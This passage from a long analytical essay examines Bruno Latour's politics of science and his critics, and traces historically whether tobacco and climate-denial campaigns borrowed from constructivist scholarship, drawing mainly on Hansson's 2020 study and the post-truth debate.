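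| Requirement | What it asks of people | Hormone treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Take account of whatever turns up, even if it is unwelcome | In 2002 a large American trial finds more heart attacks and breast cancers among women taking combined hormones, which many doctors had thought protected the heart |
| Consultation | Hear those who are affected or know something relevant | Women with severe symptoms, heart and cancer specialists, statisticians, manufacturers |
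| Hierarchy | Rank the newcomer against what people already accept and value | Extra cancers and heart attacks, against relief from hot flushes and fewer broken hips |
| Institution | Settle the matter, and do not reopen it without cause | New prescribing advice and warnings on the packet |

Perplexity and consultation make up the power to take into account, and hierarchy and institution make up the power to put in order. History of Anthropology Review's *Composing the Cosmos with Bruno Latour* treats these powers as the two houses of the new parliament. Latour adds a third, the power to follow up, because he regards each settlement as an experiment that people have to learn from. For example, doctors changed their advice on hormones again after later analyses suggested that the risks were lower for women who started soon after the menopause.

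On this scheme, a badly made fact is one that has skipped a step. The belief that hormones protected the heart had rested largely on comparisons between women who chose the treatment and women who didn't, and those who chose it tended to be healthier and better off already. Doctors had moved to institution without enough perplexity. Luntz broke a different rule when he advised politicians to keep open a question about global warming that researchers had largely closed, because he had no new finding to justify it.

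### Would the procedure catch a bad gathering?

The hormone trial exposed the mistake because its organisers randomly assigned women to hormones or dummy pills. Consulting more people would not have exposed it. Latour leaves room for such tests. In the extracts that Philobiblon gives, reality and "recalcitrance", roughly a thing's capacity to resist what people expect of it, help to define the members of the collective. But the procedure's four requirements don't specify how much resistance is enough to reject a claim, or when people have consulted enough.

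Some of Latour's readers think he avoided judging on principle. Duffau (2026), in *Bruno Latour ensorcelé*, a review of a book by the philosopher Frédéric Fruteau de Laclos, reads Latour as denying that anyone has the right to sort good practices from bad, and calls this refusal questionable. On a personal blog, Nehrlich praises the admission procedure for making the collective discuss its choices openly, and finds it general enough to describe a union negotiating during a strike or rebels carrying out a coup. But if it describes both equally well, people will need some other way to decide which one to support.

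In *Travels without a donkey*, the sociologist Charles Turner (2015) makes a more basic complaint. He ranks Latour's fieldwork among the best of the previous thirty years but thinks the new politics rests on wishful thinking and overextended metaphors. Latour starts by comparing the modern separation of nature from society to a constitution, but he soon writes as though this constitution really existed and lacked a chapter that he could supply. Latour could reply that international bodies do bring scientists, officials and industries together over things such as the climate. He later said that the parliament was almost in operation, citing the 2009 Copenhagen summit among other examples, but that summit ended without binding limits on emissions.

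Iraq is a better test, because Latour chose the example himself and the answer is now known. He says in the essay that a gathering can be very sturdy as long as nobody limits the number of participants in advance. On 5 February 2003 the American secretary of state showed the Security Council satellite photographs and recordings of intercepted conversations as proof that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. The Council's fifteen members and Iraq took part in the public meeting, yet the stockpiles did not exist. Due process would still have given people who did not know this a good reason to object, because the UN's inspectors wanted months more to search and the United States invaded in March without waiting. The procedure can therefore reveal a rushed decision, but it could not have shown whether Iraq had the weapons. For that, the Council needed inspectors who were free to search and to report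 that they had found nothing.

### Latour and the climate scientists

Latour opens *An Inquiry into Modes of Existence* (2012) with a meeting at which a French industrialist asks a climatologist why anyone should believe him. Ava Kofman recounts the climatologist's answer in her New York Times article *Bruno Latour, the Post-Truth Philosopher, Mounts a Defense of Science* (2018). He described how his field worked rather than appealing to the authority of science. He cited its many researchers, its system for verifying data, its peer review, and its network of weather stations, buoys, satellites and computers, and said the deniers had nothing comparable. Latour was delighted to hear a scientist defend a finding by explaining how people had made it.

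The climatologist's answer was good mostly because the satellites, buoys and weather stations in the network take their measurements in different ways, so a fault in one is likely to show up as a disagreement with the others. An equally large organisation in which everyone copied the same instrument would deserve much less trust.

In *Down to Earth*, published in French in 2017 and in English in 2018, Latour wrote that "facts remain robust only when they are supported by a common culture", along with trustworthy institutions, reasonably reliable media and a more or less decent public life. He thought scientists were wrong to expect that more data and better teaching alone would defeat denial.

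Alan Sokal, the physicist behind the *Social Text* hoax, complained to the newspaper about Kofman's profile. Gelman (2018), in *Alan Sokal writes*, published Sokal's objection that "muddying the distinction between facts and assertions of fact" makes it harder to think about the problem. The objection is right, and it applies to Latour's sentence too. Carbon dioxide traps heat however reliable the newspapers are, but whether people accept this depends on a common culture. If governments closed every weather station, they would know much less about the warming, but it would continue. Gelman, a statistician, agreed with Sokal that Latour was slippery and had a "goofy view of science", but thought that Latour must have owed some of his success to gaps in earlier accounts of science.

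Latour also went back to fieldwork. He joined scientists who study the "critical zone", the thin layer between the lower atmosphere and the bedrock where life on land exists. Kofman went with him to an observatory in the Vosges mountains, where a gravimeter tracked the water held in the hillside by measuring changes in gravity, and was sensitive enough to register the movement of the distant ocean. "Beautiful — you must be really proud," Latour told the scientists. He had found the usual pictures of the critical zone "a total disaster" because they reduced it to a thin line around a large planet. In a paper with the geochemist Jérôme Gaillardet and the landscape architect Alexandra Arènes, he proposed a new one. Gaillardet told The New York Times that Latour's questions, for example about how living organisms affect geological processes, were hard to answer because they pushed specialists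 outside their fields. He thought the collaboration had changed how earth scientists think. Latour contributed mostly questions and a better diagram, and this is about as close as anyone has come to showing an assembling critic at work.

### Was it a retreat?

New Humanist, which also wrongly called Luntz a Republican senator, reported that Latour "now worries that he has gone too far". But in *Facing Gaia*, Latour told scientists who thought he had stopped being a relativist that "It is not I who have changed". He said they had come under attack and discovered how badly the usual philosophy of science protected them. In *The Critical Zone of Science and Politics*, an interview recorded in October 2017, Paulson (2018) pressed him on the irony of scientists now asking for his help. Latour answered that the irony was "to do the same thing and to be accused of two different things". He said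 he had shown in 1979 how much support science needs in order to be objective, including journals, instruments and money, and that he was still showing it.

Other evidence makes this seem a little too simple. In the 2004 essay he had admitted to a mistake about how to criticise facts. He told Paulson that he had wanted to knock scientists off their pedestal "a little bit because I was young". In an interview with the journal *Science*, also in October 2017, he reportedly accepted that the earlier criticism had created a basis for antiscientific thinking and so helped prepare the way for climate denial. He now wanted to help rebuild trust in science. In a note on his website, *An interview in Science magazine about alternative facts and "science wars"* (2017), he dismissed the quarrels of the 1990s as "a tempest in a teapot" compared with the real war over climate science. He told The New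 York Times that he and his colleagues had enjoyed developing their critique "because we were so sure of the authority of science", which he had relied on without asking what would happen if it weakened.

Latour never withdrew his theory that facts depend on people, instruments and institutions, which he held from *Laboratory Life* to *Down to Earth*. He stopped using it to debunk, and he changed his mind about who needed his help. His later summaries also make the early work sound milder than it was. *Laboratory Life* claims that "out-there-ness" is a consequence of scientific work, and a reader could understandably fail to realise that the book was explaining what science needs in order to be objective.

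### Does he contradict himself about the climate?

Stamenkovic, a philosopher of science, thinks Latour's later position is incoherent. In *Facing Gaia*, Latour describes the human origin of climate change as probably the best documented and most objectively developed knowledge people have ever had before acting, but he also says that "objective" means only "robust enough to resist objections". Stamenkovic asks why anyone should fear a dangerous level of carbon dioxide if the danger exists only inside a network of scientists. In an older article about whether the pharaoh Ramses II died of tuberculosis, Latour wrote, "Before Koch, the bacillus has no real existence," referring to Robert Koch, the German doctor who identified the bacterium in 1882. Stamenkovic cites this sentence and remarks that Latour does not explain what the pharaoh really died of.

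The best reply comes from Latour's passage on Climategate, the 2009 affair in which someone hacked climate scientists' emails at the University of East Anglia and opponents presented them as proof of fraud. Latour mocks the idea that people had to choose between a warming that was "actually real" in nature and a certainty that came from networks of scientists exchanging emails and interpreting data. He accepts both, without contradiction, because the first claim is about the planet and the second is about how people came to be sure. Stamenkovic concedes that the passage seems balanced but suspects that Latour puts the two claims side by side only for effect.

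The sentence about the bacillus is harder to defend. If it means that nobody could diagnose tuberculosis before Koch, it is true but not very interesting. Taken literally, it implies that carbon dioxide could not have warmed anything until somebody measured it. So Stamenkovic is right that Latour's books contain a modest claim and an extravagant one, and that Latour never clearly dropped the second. But Stamenkovic also calls Latour's acceptance of climate change "pseudo-profound bullshit", a show of concern for truth put on to look credible. Inconsistency is weak evidence for that charge about Latour's motives, because many sincere people hold inconsistent views.

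### Should climate scientists admit to being political?

When opponents accused climate scientists of being political, Latour advised the scientists to answer "Yes, of course!" He meant politics in the sense of speaking for things that have no voice of their own, and he thought scientists would be more believable if they said where they stood and what they feared. In other passages he went much further, calling the authority of scientists who side with the Earth "fully political" and describing them as a people with enemies who sometimes win and sometimes lose.

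Stamenkovic thinks this discards the one thing that separates climate scientists from deniers, their established facts. He finds nothing in Latour to distinguish those facts from the deniers' "alternative facts." He also quotes Andreas Malm, a Swedish writer on climate politics, who argues that for Latour the scientists have merely attracted more allies than the deniers. Malm noted that Latour had yet to say what followed from this view now that deniers had reached the world's most powerful government.

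Latour has a partial answer in a passage that Stamenkovic reproduces, where he bases scientists' authority on "a very strange system of election and proofs". Stamenkovic gives little weight to the word "proofs", but an alliance that has to produce proofs is under a constraint that an ordinary political alliance can escape. Even so, "fully political" describes such an alliance poorly. Seguin and Vinck, in *Science Is Politics By Other Means Revisited*, observe that scholars in science studies have mostly taken Latour's slogan for granted for forty years and made remarkably little effort to explain it, while natural scientists have protested loudly. A climatologist might agree that forecasts have political consequences but deny that an election could change the forecasts.

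Latour also predicted that people would find science more credible the more they saw of how researchers make it. Stamenkovic disagrees, citing survey research showing that Climategate, which gave the public an unusually close look, damaged climate scientists' credibility in the United States. Climategate wasn't a fair test of Latour's idea, because the public saw stolen messages that opponents had selected, and nobody patiently explained them. But scientists can't always choose who describes their work, and any candid account will contain lines that an opponent can use. Stamenkovic also points out that Latour's warlike language fits badly with science, since researchers are supposed to share their results with everyone, including people they regard as enemies. He doesn't object to scientists campaigning, as long as they keep it separate from their research.

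### Criticising the powerful

Some critics think that Latour's proposal makes it harder to blame anyone. Latour holds that nonhumans help make things happen. Malm, whom Stamenkovic follows here, argues that this spreads responsibility for global warming over the coal, the oil and the atmosphere as well as the people who profited from burning the fuel. A rule against limiting the participants in advance has a similar drawback, since it lets an oil company's lobbyist take part. Latour would reply that everyone may question the lobbyist, as they may any spokesperson, but that helps only if the others have the time and money to do it.

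Giraud and Aghassi-Isfahani (2020), in *Post-Truths, Common Worlds, and Critical Politics*, find Latour's later work promising as a "third path" but object to his attack on critique. They write about a time when calls to "return to the facts" came with prominent attacks on gender studies, postcolonial theory and feminist science studies. Scholars in those fields argue that people's knowledge depends partly on their social position. Because Latour is a famous colleague of these scholars, their opponents may be glad to quote his claim that critique has run out of steam.

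Latour did not always follow his own advice. In *Down to Earth* he accuses elites of coldly betraying ordinary people and spreading disinformation to hide climate change from them. Stamenkovic calls this conspiracism. The accusation does resemble the appeals to "powerful agents hidden in the dark" that Latour had complained about in 2004, and he would need to name the people involved and produce documents to show that it was anything better. Still, it shows that he thought a critic could blame the powerful.

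Latour's first fieldwork, in Ivory Coast, is a better model. He traced complaints about how African pupils thought to the order of their lessons. "It was clearly a racist situation," he told The New York Times, one hidden behind explanations about minds and cultures. He reached that judgement by putting together the details of a curriculum, which is what he later asked critics to do. But he also exposed what lay behind a respectable explanation, which a critic who had given up debunking could not have done.

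## Whether climate denial drew on constructivist scholarship

Latour worried that climate deniers had picked up arguments from science studies, but he never tried to find out what any of them had read. Researchers who have since looked found little sign that deniers learned their tactics from scholars, though they found that some scholars had doubted global warming themselves.

### The tobacco precedent

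Climate deniers' main tactic, manufactured doubt, is older than science studies. It consists of deliberately making a well-supported finding look unsettled in order to delay regulation. In 1950 researchers published solid evidence that smoking damages health. In 1954 the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that they would do better to support science than to shun it. They could then give money and publicity to scientists who doubted that smoking caused disease, to prolong the argument after the evidence should have ended it. "Doubt is our product," an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo.

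Bloor set out the strong programme in 1976, and Latour and Woolgar published *Laboratory Life* in 1979. By then the companies had been manufacturing doubt for more than twenty years, so they can't have learned it from constructivists.

Tobacco companies did eventually turn to social scientists. In *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, the public health researcher Kenneth Rochel de Camargo (2026) recounts that the medical evidence became so strong that in the late 1970s the industry began to talk about smokers' freedom instead. In *Tobacco industry sociological programs to influence public beliefs about smoking*, Landman, Cortese and Glantz (2008) describe a project, run by the multinational companies from 1979 to 1989, that recruited social scientists to defend smoking without mentioning health. The scholars did not fully acknowledge their ties to the industry. One resulting argument,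 Landman wrote separately, was that anti-tobacco campaigners acted out of self-interest.

The tobacco industry's recruits included the sociologist Peter Berger, who had written *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966) with Thomas Luckmann, the book that made the phrase famous. According to SourceWatch's wiki entry *Peter L. Berger*, he attended executive meetings at Philip Morris and called supporters of tobacco control "fanatical". A 1980 industry progress report described his main assignment as demonstrating that anti-smoking activists had "a special agenda which serves their own purposes". The industry thus went to a founder of constructivism for a pedigree argument, one that judges a claim by where it came from or whom it serves.

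This link between constructivism and a corporate campaign is real but slightly misleading. Berger and Luckmann wrote mainly about how people come to take everyday social life for granted, and no one needs a theory of knowledge to accuse campaigners of having an agenda. Berger was also a leading conservative thinker who denounced postmodernism, as the political scientist Frank Fischer (2019) points out in *Knowledge politics and post-truth in climate denial*, so he hardly fits the picture of a left-wing critic whose ideas others misused.

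### How the tactic reached the climate

By 1991 other industries were doing the same to climate science. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen (2005), in *Technocracy, Democracy, and U.S. Climate Politics*, describes the Information Council for the Environment, an advertising campaign paid for by electric utilities, coal companies and manufacturers facing proposed energy taxes. Its planners wrote that they wanted to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". In one advertisement they claimed that Minneapolis had got colder over the past fifty years, which was false, and one city's temperature is poor evidence of the planet's. Test marketing had suggested that less educated people were the most receptive, and the planners bought time during broadcasts by the conservative host Rush Limbaugh, who had about twenty million listeners and viewers a week. They also enlisted three sceptical scientists,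 Robert Balling, Sherwood Idso and Patrick Michaels.

In 1998 the physicist Frederick Seitz wrote to tens of thousands of American scientists to ask them to sign a petition against the Kyoto Protocol. Seitz was a former president of the National Academy of Sciences and chaired the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank. His letter came with a paper laid out to look like an article from the Academy's own journal, though nobody had peer-reviewed it. More than 15,000 people signed. Critics added "Dr Geri Halliwell", using the name of one of the Spice Girls, to show that the organisers weren't checking signatures.

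Seitz had earlier overseen a medical research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway follow him and a few other physicists from one such dispute to the next in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). The tactic could evidently spread from tobacco to climate disputes without drawing on constructivist scholarship.

The Luntz memo that so disturbed Latour continued this work. Luntz reasoned that voters thought scientists disagreed about global warming, and that voters would change their minds if they came to believe the science was settled. He therefore advised Republicans to make the lack of certainty a primary issue while they still could. He also told them to stress their commitment to "sound science", a phrase already familiar in Congress. George Brown, a senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had complained in 1996 that he kept hearing it, "like a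 mantra", from members with little or no experience of how science works.

### What the deniers asked of science

A politician who wants to wait for certainty implies that science can provide it. De Camargo lists eleven tactics that denialists use, including "impossible expectations", which means demanding complete certainty or setting a new requirement whenever scientists meet the old one. *Post-truth?*, Sismondo's (2017) editorial in *Social Studies of Science*, gives the example of Scott Pruitt, President Trump's choice to run the Environmental Protection Agency. Pruitt's official position was that there was not yet enough evidence to establish that human activity was changing the climate.

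Constructivists don't think any science could satisfy people who demand proof that excludes every conceivable alternative. In Latour and Woolgar's account of TRF, researchers didn't wait for such proof and stopped doubting the structure when a spectrum left them no plausible way to keep doubting it. Luntz was relying on an idealised picture of science that Latour had long attacked.

Lahsen found that both sides of the climate dispute presented the science as settled. Seitz's mailing included a newspaper article headed "Science Has Spoken", and environmental activists also tended to play down uncertainties that did not suit them. Scientists who admitted to having values were attacked for it. John Houghton, a leader of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, wrote in a popular book that his Christian values informed his view of the environment. Richard Lindzen, a sceptical atmospheric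 scientist at MIT, publicly suggested that Houghton was acting on a religious need to oppose materialism, and Houghton left the passage out of the second edition. Lindzen had faced similar attacks himself after telling a journalist that his scepticism was partly "theological". A constructivist would have told both men that every scientist has values, and that people should look at how each of them had reached his conclusions.

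So the memo is poor evidence of borrowing, but it doesn't rule borrowing out. Luntz's argument relies on two premises, that climate science depends on assumptions and judgement and that science fit to guide policy does not. Constructivists reject the second premise, but they had repeatedly shown that science depends on judgement, and a lobbyist could use that finding while ignoring the rest of their work. To find out whether anybody did, someone had to trace who used the scholars' writing.

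### Hansson's search

In 2020, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson published a study of how social scientists and humanities scholars had treated climate science. He searched many bibliographical sources and read work in English, German, French, Spanish and the Scandinavian languages. He was interested in "academic epistemic relativists", by which he meant scholars in social constructivism, the strong programme, deconstructionism, postmodernism and much of science studies. This is a very mixed group, and many in it would dislike the label.

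Hansson looked for evidence that scholars had produced arguments deniers could use, that scholars had supported denial themselves, or that deniers had drawn on scholars' work or asked for their help. He considered the first kind of evidence the weakest and dealt with it briefly.

Hansson easily found relativist claims in constructivist scholarship. Barnes had written in 1974 that nobody can objectively rank belief systems by how close they come to reality, and Bloor had written in 1976 that all knowledge is relative to the local situation of the people who produce it. Hansson quotes the philosopher Hans Radder's joke that if the hole in the ozone layer were identical with people's talk about it, they could close it by changing the subject and keep using the same aerosols. The joke is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks that nature plays no part in what becomes a fact. It doesn't apply to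 Bloor, who rejected that view, or to the modest claim that people had to work to find out about the hole.

Some sociologists made a more telling criticism of their own approach. In 1990 Pam Scott, Evelleen Richards and Brian Martin observed that a symmetrical approach to a scientific dispute "is almost always more useful to the side with less scientific credibility". That seems right, because the party with better evidence loses more when a sociologist sets the evidence aside to treat both parties alike. In 1996 Malcolm Ashmore, another sociologist of science, took this reasoning to an uncomfortable conclusion. He wrote that the tobacco companies had lost the argument about health, so they were now the underdogs, and they, not the dying smoker, could use the sociology of scientific knowledge.

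Richards went further and thought a critical analyst could properly drop neutrality and seek justice for underdogs. Hansson suspects this sympathy explains much of what he found next. A scholar who sides with the losers of scientific arguments will quite often be supporting people who are wrong.

### Scholars who doubted the warming themselves

Defenders of constructivism had said that critics were attacking a straw man, because constructivists did not deny that environmental problems were real. Hansson was surprised to find that several constructivists had denied this or come close to it in the early 1990s, and that climate science was one of their favourite examples.

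His longest case concerns Frederick Buttel (1948–2005), a leading American environmental sociologist. In 1990 Buttel and two colleagues wrote that scientists' agreement about the greenhouse effect went beyond the evidence. Two years later Buttel and Peter Taylor advised sociologists to treat claims about the global climate as ordinary social constructions, or as products of interests and class structure. They criticised colleagues who had taken global warming more or less at face value.

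Buttel and his co-authors offered several explanations for why so many people believed in global warming. The decline of the traditional working class had left a political vacuum, which green movements were filling. Some energy companies would gain if governments taxed coal out of existence. Global warming also gave environmentalists a single justification for everything they already wanted, from saving rainforests to conserving energy, so they no longer had to defend each goal on its merits. Buttel and his co-authors called the environmental movement's message a "noble lie".

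Hansson notes that they never considered the strength of the evidence as an explanation. He suggests that the symmetry rule, a rule of neutrality, may have led them to leave it out, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they didn't follow the rule. They explained belief in global warming by interests and rhetoric, yet they credited Reid Bryson, a climatologist who rejected it, with "purely scientific grounds". They relied on a 1989 report from the Marshall Institute to support their own doubts. They looked for interests behind belief in global warming but not behind the institute's report, which is much closer to the double standard that Latour complained of in 2004 than to neutrality.

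They also made a better argument, that talk of a common threat to humanity can hide conflicts between rich and poor countries, and that people might use climate policy to obstruct development in the poor ones. This is a serious point about who should pay for cutting emissions, and it doesn't depend on any doubt about the warming.

Buttel quickly changed his mind. In 1993 he wrote in the newsletter of the American Sociological Association's section on environment and technology that no strong-programme dissection of environmental knowledge "will or should change the reality of global environmental problems". But in the 1994 version of their article, he and Taylor left in their earlier view that global environmental change was at least as much a social construction as a physical reality.

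Other scholars made briefer remarks. The British sociologist Nick Fox asked in 1991 whether the greenhouse effect was "a new paranoia to replace the Cold War". In 1994 the American environmental historian William Cronon criticised a colleague for writing about the greenhouse effect as though the science had some objective authority, and wondered whether he was "a closet realist". A year later Cronon thought the warming was probably real, but he dismissed climate models based on a report by Patrick Michaels, one of the scientists coal and electricity companies had enlisted in 1991. In a 1995 handbook of science studies, Steven Yearley used a recent paper on the solar cycle to show how scientists might have to abandon what they "know" about global warming. Other researchers had already shown in 1992 that the sun contributed much less to warming than greenhouse gases did.

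The British sociologist Brian Wynne is a harder case. Between 1994 and 1996 he argued that the computer models behind the UN panel's reports descended from weather models, which could forecast no more than about twelve days ahead. So apparent discoveries about the climate might owe a good deal to the modellers' culture. Wynne knew that such observations could contribute to a "political demolition" of the case for controlling emissions, and he said scholars should not be afraid to question the science. But he also wrote that he was not suggesting the threats "do not really exist", and he wanted nothing to do with the fossil fuel lobby. He thought governments could justify cutting emissions on other grounds, such as precaution or the fact that many of the measures were worth taking anyway. Hansson replies, correctly, that a measure loses urgency when people drop one of the reasons for it.

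Wynne's comparison of climate modelling with weather forecasting was a bad one, because a climate modeller needs to predict only averages over many years, not the weather on a particular day. Anyone in London can predict that July will be warmer than January without knowing whether it will rain on 14 July. By 2010 Wynne himself described climate modelling as very different from weather forecasting, and thought the UN panel might be seriously understating the problem. He also said that the constructivist approach "was never about straightforward denial". That is a reasonable description of his own case, since Hansson defines denial as rejecting the overwhelming evidence for a significant and harmful human effect on the climate, and Wynne had questioned how much authority one kind of evidence should have.

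Hansson does not say what proportion of the field these scholars made up. The American sociologists Riley Dunlap and William Catton wrote in 1994 that only a few environmental sociologists in their country had published on global environmental change, and that most of those few took a similar line to Fox. Most sociologists in the early 1990s were not writing about the climate.

### Looking for the borrowers

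Hansson found much less evidence that deniers had used constructivist work. The closest to a direct connection is the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1930–1993), who founded the cultural theory of risk with the British anthropologist Mary Douglas. The theory holds that people choose which dangers to fear partly to support the way of life they prefer. In 1992 Wildavsky wrote the introduction to a book by Robert Balling, another of the scientists from the 1991 advertising campaign, that disputed global warming. Wildavsky called the warming an "environmental scare" and thought the greater danger was people who would control everyone's behaviour in its name. He also sat on the board of the Science and Environmental Policy Project, which the physicist Fred Singer had founded to dispute environmental science.

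His last book, *But Is It True?* (1995), covered many environmental scares. On global warming, he argued from temperature records for the United States, which covers about 2% of the Earth's surface. His students, most of whom had no scientific background, helped him assess the science.

In a 2022 reply to Hansson, three former collaborators of Douglas and Wildavsky pointed out that Wildavsky had written in *But Is It True?* that theories like his were "out of place in determining risk consequences". Hansson had quoted another passage from the same page, in which Wildavsky attributed the campaign against technology to egalitarians who wanted to weaken corporate capitalism. The two passages are consistent, because Wildavsky decided from his own reading of the science that the danger was small and then used his theory to explain why other people thought it was large. His climate denial came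 from that reading, and he could have reached it without the theory.

The collaborators had a better objection to Hansson's standard of influence. He had argued that historians rarely trace an idea fully from one person to another, and usually assume that someone who argues for a view in public helps to spread it. They replied that, by this standard, cultural theorists had influenced the Paris Agreement of 2015, because it resembles the kind of treaty those theorists had long recommended. They did not really claim this, but the example shows that the standard requires little evidence to assign credit or blame.

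Their defence of a 2003 article was weaker. In it, Douglas and two of these collaborators declined to treat one group's predictions as "inherently more rational or accurate than another's". The collaborators said the article was about citizens' outlooks on policy. Hansson replied by quoting its closing paragraphs, in which the three ask whether global warming puts the future of the world at risk and say they don't have the answer. His reading is the natural one. But he also said in his reply that cultural theory had never been his main target and was not among the traditions he had listed at the start. That weakens his case a little, because the scholar with the closest ties to organised climate denial came from outside those traditions.

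Steve Fuller, a science studies scholar and sociologist at the University of Warwick, has written that climate scientists' predictions changed from freezing to warming within his lifetime and might well change again. In fact, few climate scientists ever predicted freezing. Fuller thinks that climate deniers have helped his field by showing that people outside it can use its arguments effectively, and he describes his position as an "embrace of the post-truth condition". Since 2016 he has held a fellowship at the Breakthrough Institute, an American organisation that accepts climate change but opposes much of what most experts want done about it. These are the views of one constructivist, and they don't show that deniers got their arguments from him or his colleagues.

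In one clear case, an opponent of established science named constructivist scholarship as a source. Phillip Johnson, a law professor, helped invent intelligent design, the version of creationism in which living things show signs of a designer's work. He cited the strong programme as one of the tools he used against evolutionary science. Creationists had opposed evolution for a century without it, so it can't have made much difference to what he believed, but it gave him an argument to make to universities.

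In 1996 the American scholar Sheila Jasanoff reported that companies had approached her several times as a possible expert. One was defending a lawsuit over a discharge of dioxin, a group of drinks manufacturers wanted relief from federal regulations, and asbestos manufacturers hoped to avoid paying for its removal from public buildings. They all wanted her to help them resist their opponents' "claims to scientific credibility", rather than to support a particular scientific claim. She turned them all down, but corporate toxicologists still quoted her to argue against strict chemical regulation, an argument she did not accept.

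So some companies had noticed that constructivist scholarship could be useful well before Latour began to worry about it. Hansson found only one other scholar who had recorded such offers, and those came from alternative medicine. Perhaps companies rarely made them, or perhaps the scholars who accepted did not write about it.

Of these cases, only Wildavsky's and Fuller's concern the climate. In the climate debate, most of the borrowing that Hansson documented was by scholars from contrarian sources. Buttel relied on the Marshall Institute, Cronon on Michaels, and Wildavsky on a range of contrarian and industry-sponsored sources. Latour had imagined the reverse, with the critics' weapons smuggled across a border to the wrong party.

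### Why the criticism faded

By the end of the 1990s, scholars in science studies had almost stopped attacking climate science. Hansson doubts that stronger evidence persuaded them. Scientists already agreed by 1988 that people were warming the planet, he says, and the evidence did not change dramatically in the years when the scholars stopped. He thinks they probably stopped because the politics had changed. Corporations began to attack climate science openly in the early 1990s, so a left-leaning sociologist who kept doubting the warming would have been on the same side as coal lobbyists.

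Some testimony supports him. Wynne wrote in 1996 that sociologists who deconstruct scientific knowledge may find themselves with unwelcome allies. In 2010 the sociologists Reiner Grundmann and Nico Stehr said that colleagues avoided the subject for fear of helping the sceptics. Fuller has complained of much the same thing, though he has an interest in portraying his critics as timid. None of the scholars who changed their minds gave this as their own reason.

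The dates fit Hansson's explanation less well. In 1992 Buttel and Taylor were still puzzled by the lack of intense corporate opposition, although the Information Council for the Environment had run its advertisements the year before. Academic articles take a long time to appear, so perhaps they hadn't heard about the advertisements when they wrote. Buttel's reversal in 1993 would then fit the explanation. But Wynne published his criticisms from 1994 to 1996, when he knew about the fossil fuel lobby and said so. If finding themselves on the same side as the lobby was enough to silence constructivists, Wynne should have stopped sooner.

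Hansson also understates how much the evidence changed. In 1990 the UN panel was certain that emissions would add to the greenhouse effect, but it said the warming observed so far might be largely natural and an unequivocal answer was probably a decade or more away. In 1995 it found that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate. By 2001 it judged that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the recent warming. A scholar who had doubts in 1992 could reasonably have dropped them by 2001. The group is too small, and its members left too little record of their motives, to tell how much of their change of view was due to evidence and how much to embarrassment.

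Hansson criticised Buttel for tracing environmentalists' beliefs to their interests and leaving out the evidence, but his own explanation is similar in that it traces the sociologists' silence to their political loyalties. He did consider the evidence first, though, and he calls his explanation a hypothesis.

### The quarrel over post-truth

Scholars in science studies had argued about their own responsibility before Hansson wrote about it. After the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election in 2016, Oxford Dictionaries chose "post-truth" as its word of the year, defining it as describing circumstances in which emotion and personal belief influence public opinion more than objective facts. That December, Fuller wrote that his field should claim the post-truth era as its own, since post-truth only extended the field's symmetry rule to everyone.

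Sismondo, who edits the field's main journal, rejected the offer. He wrote that studies of how people construct knowledge had shown that producing it takes equipment, effort, ingenuity and ways of checking, and that "a Twitter account alone does not make what we have been calling knowledge." Scholars who said that a fact could have been otherwise, he argued, had rarely meant that it could *easily* have been otherwise.

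Collins, Evans and Weinel (2017), in *STS as science or politics*, thought this was rewriting history. Collins had himself helped to bring symmetry into the study of science. They replied that effort can't distinguish science from post-truth, because propaganda such as Goebbels's also takes hard work. In their account, sociologists had shown that politics could affect science anywhere, and had made it difficult to tell experimental work from political work. The sociologists had hoped this would open science to democratic influence, but it had also opened science to right-wing populists. Collins and colleagues left open whether the field had caused post-truth politics, and claimed only a "clear resonance" between the two, whatever the scholars had intended. They wanted the field to study what makes expertise real, as Collins and Evans had been urging since 2002. Their criticism of the field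 therefore arguably served their own research agenda, though it could still be correct.

They also observed that colleagues who claim to see no difference between science and politics are still horrified to learn that oil and tobacco companies have paid scientists to keep a dispute alive. If science were only another kind of politics, these scholars would have no reason to be shocked.

Michael Lynch (2017), in *STS, symmetry and post-truth*, defended symmetry much as Bloor had, describing it as a rule of explanation that leaves sociologists free to believe the theories they study. Saying that a dispute could have ended otherwise is different from saying that it should have, or that the losers were right. Lynch called it "the height of hubris" to suppose that his field had given anyone the means to manufacture controversies, and asked for a more convincing case that it had.

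Hansson's study answers part of this. Buttel and his colleagues first asked how people had come to believe in global warming, and then claimed that the belief went beyond the data. Lynch could rightly say that they had misunderstood symmetry, but a rule can do some harm when prominent members of a field misunderstand it in print, even if its author was not to blame. Lynch's demand that a causal link be demonstrated still stands. The literary scholar Aaron Hanlon made the same demand of people who blamed academics for Trump, in the *Washington Post* in 2018.

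*Science Studies and its Mea Culpas*, an essay in The Science Creative Quarterly, describes two kinds of evidence that would link a political movement to science studies. The link would be strong if the movement cited the field in its own literature, and weaker if it only made arguments good enough to impress a scholar in the field. The essayist found neither, only a vague likeness, as when opponents of vaccines say that drug companies are greedy. However, creationism meets the stricter test because Phillip Johnson cited science studies. Nobody has produced an equally clear example for climate denial.

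Fischer argues that deniers can reach such conclusions unaided. He cites the journalist Naomi Klein's report on a 2011 conference for climate sceptics held by the Heartland Institute, an American think tank. The speakers talked less about temperatures than about the threat to capitalism and the American way of life. They distrusted the UN panel because of who its members were and what they supposedly wanted. Joseph Bast, the institute's president, said that climate change was "the perfect thing" for the left because it was a reason to do everything they already wanted to do.

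Buttel had written almost exactly this about environmentalists in 1993, but the similarity doesn't prove that Bast borrowed the argument. He could have learned from any newspaper that the people most worried about the climate were also people he disagreed with about taxes and regulation. He also said that conservative groups had decided to take another look at the science and do their own research, and he spoke as though proper research would vindicate him. That would be strange if he had learned from constructivists that nobody's research can settle anything.

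### How far the evidence goes

There is good evidence that a few constructivists helped to cast doubt on climate science in the early 1990s, but it is less clear whether this had any effect outside universities. Buttel and Taylor's article appeared in the journal *Society & Natural Resources*, and people who wanted to doubt the warming already had plenty of other help. At about the same time, a consortium of coal suppliers and utilities spent $250,000 on a video about the benefits of carbon dioxide, and Lahsen reports that 15,000 copies were in circulation within a year.

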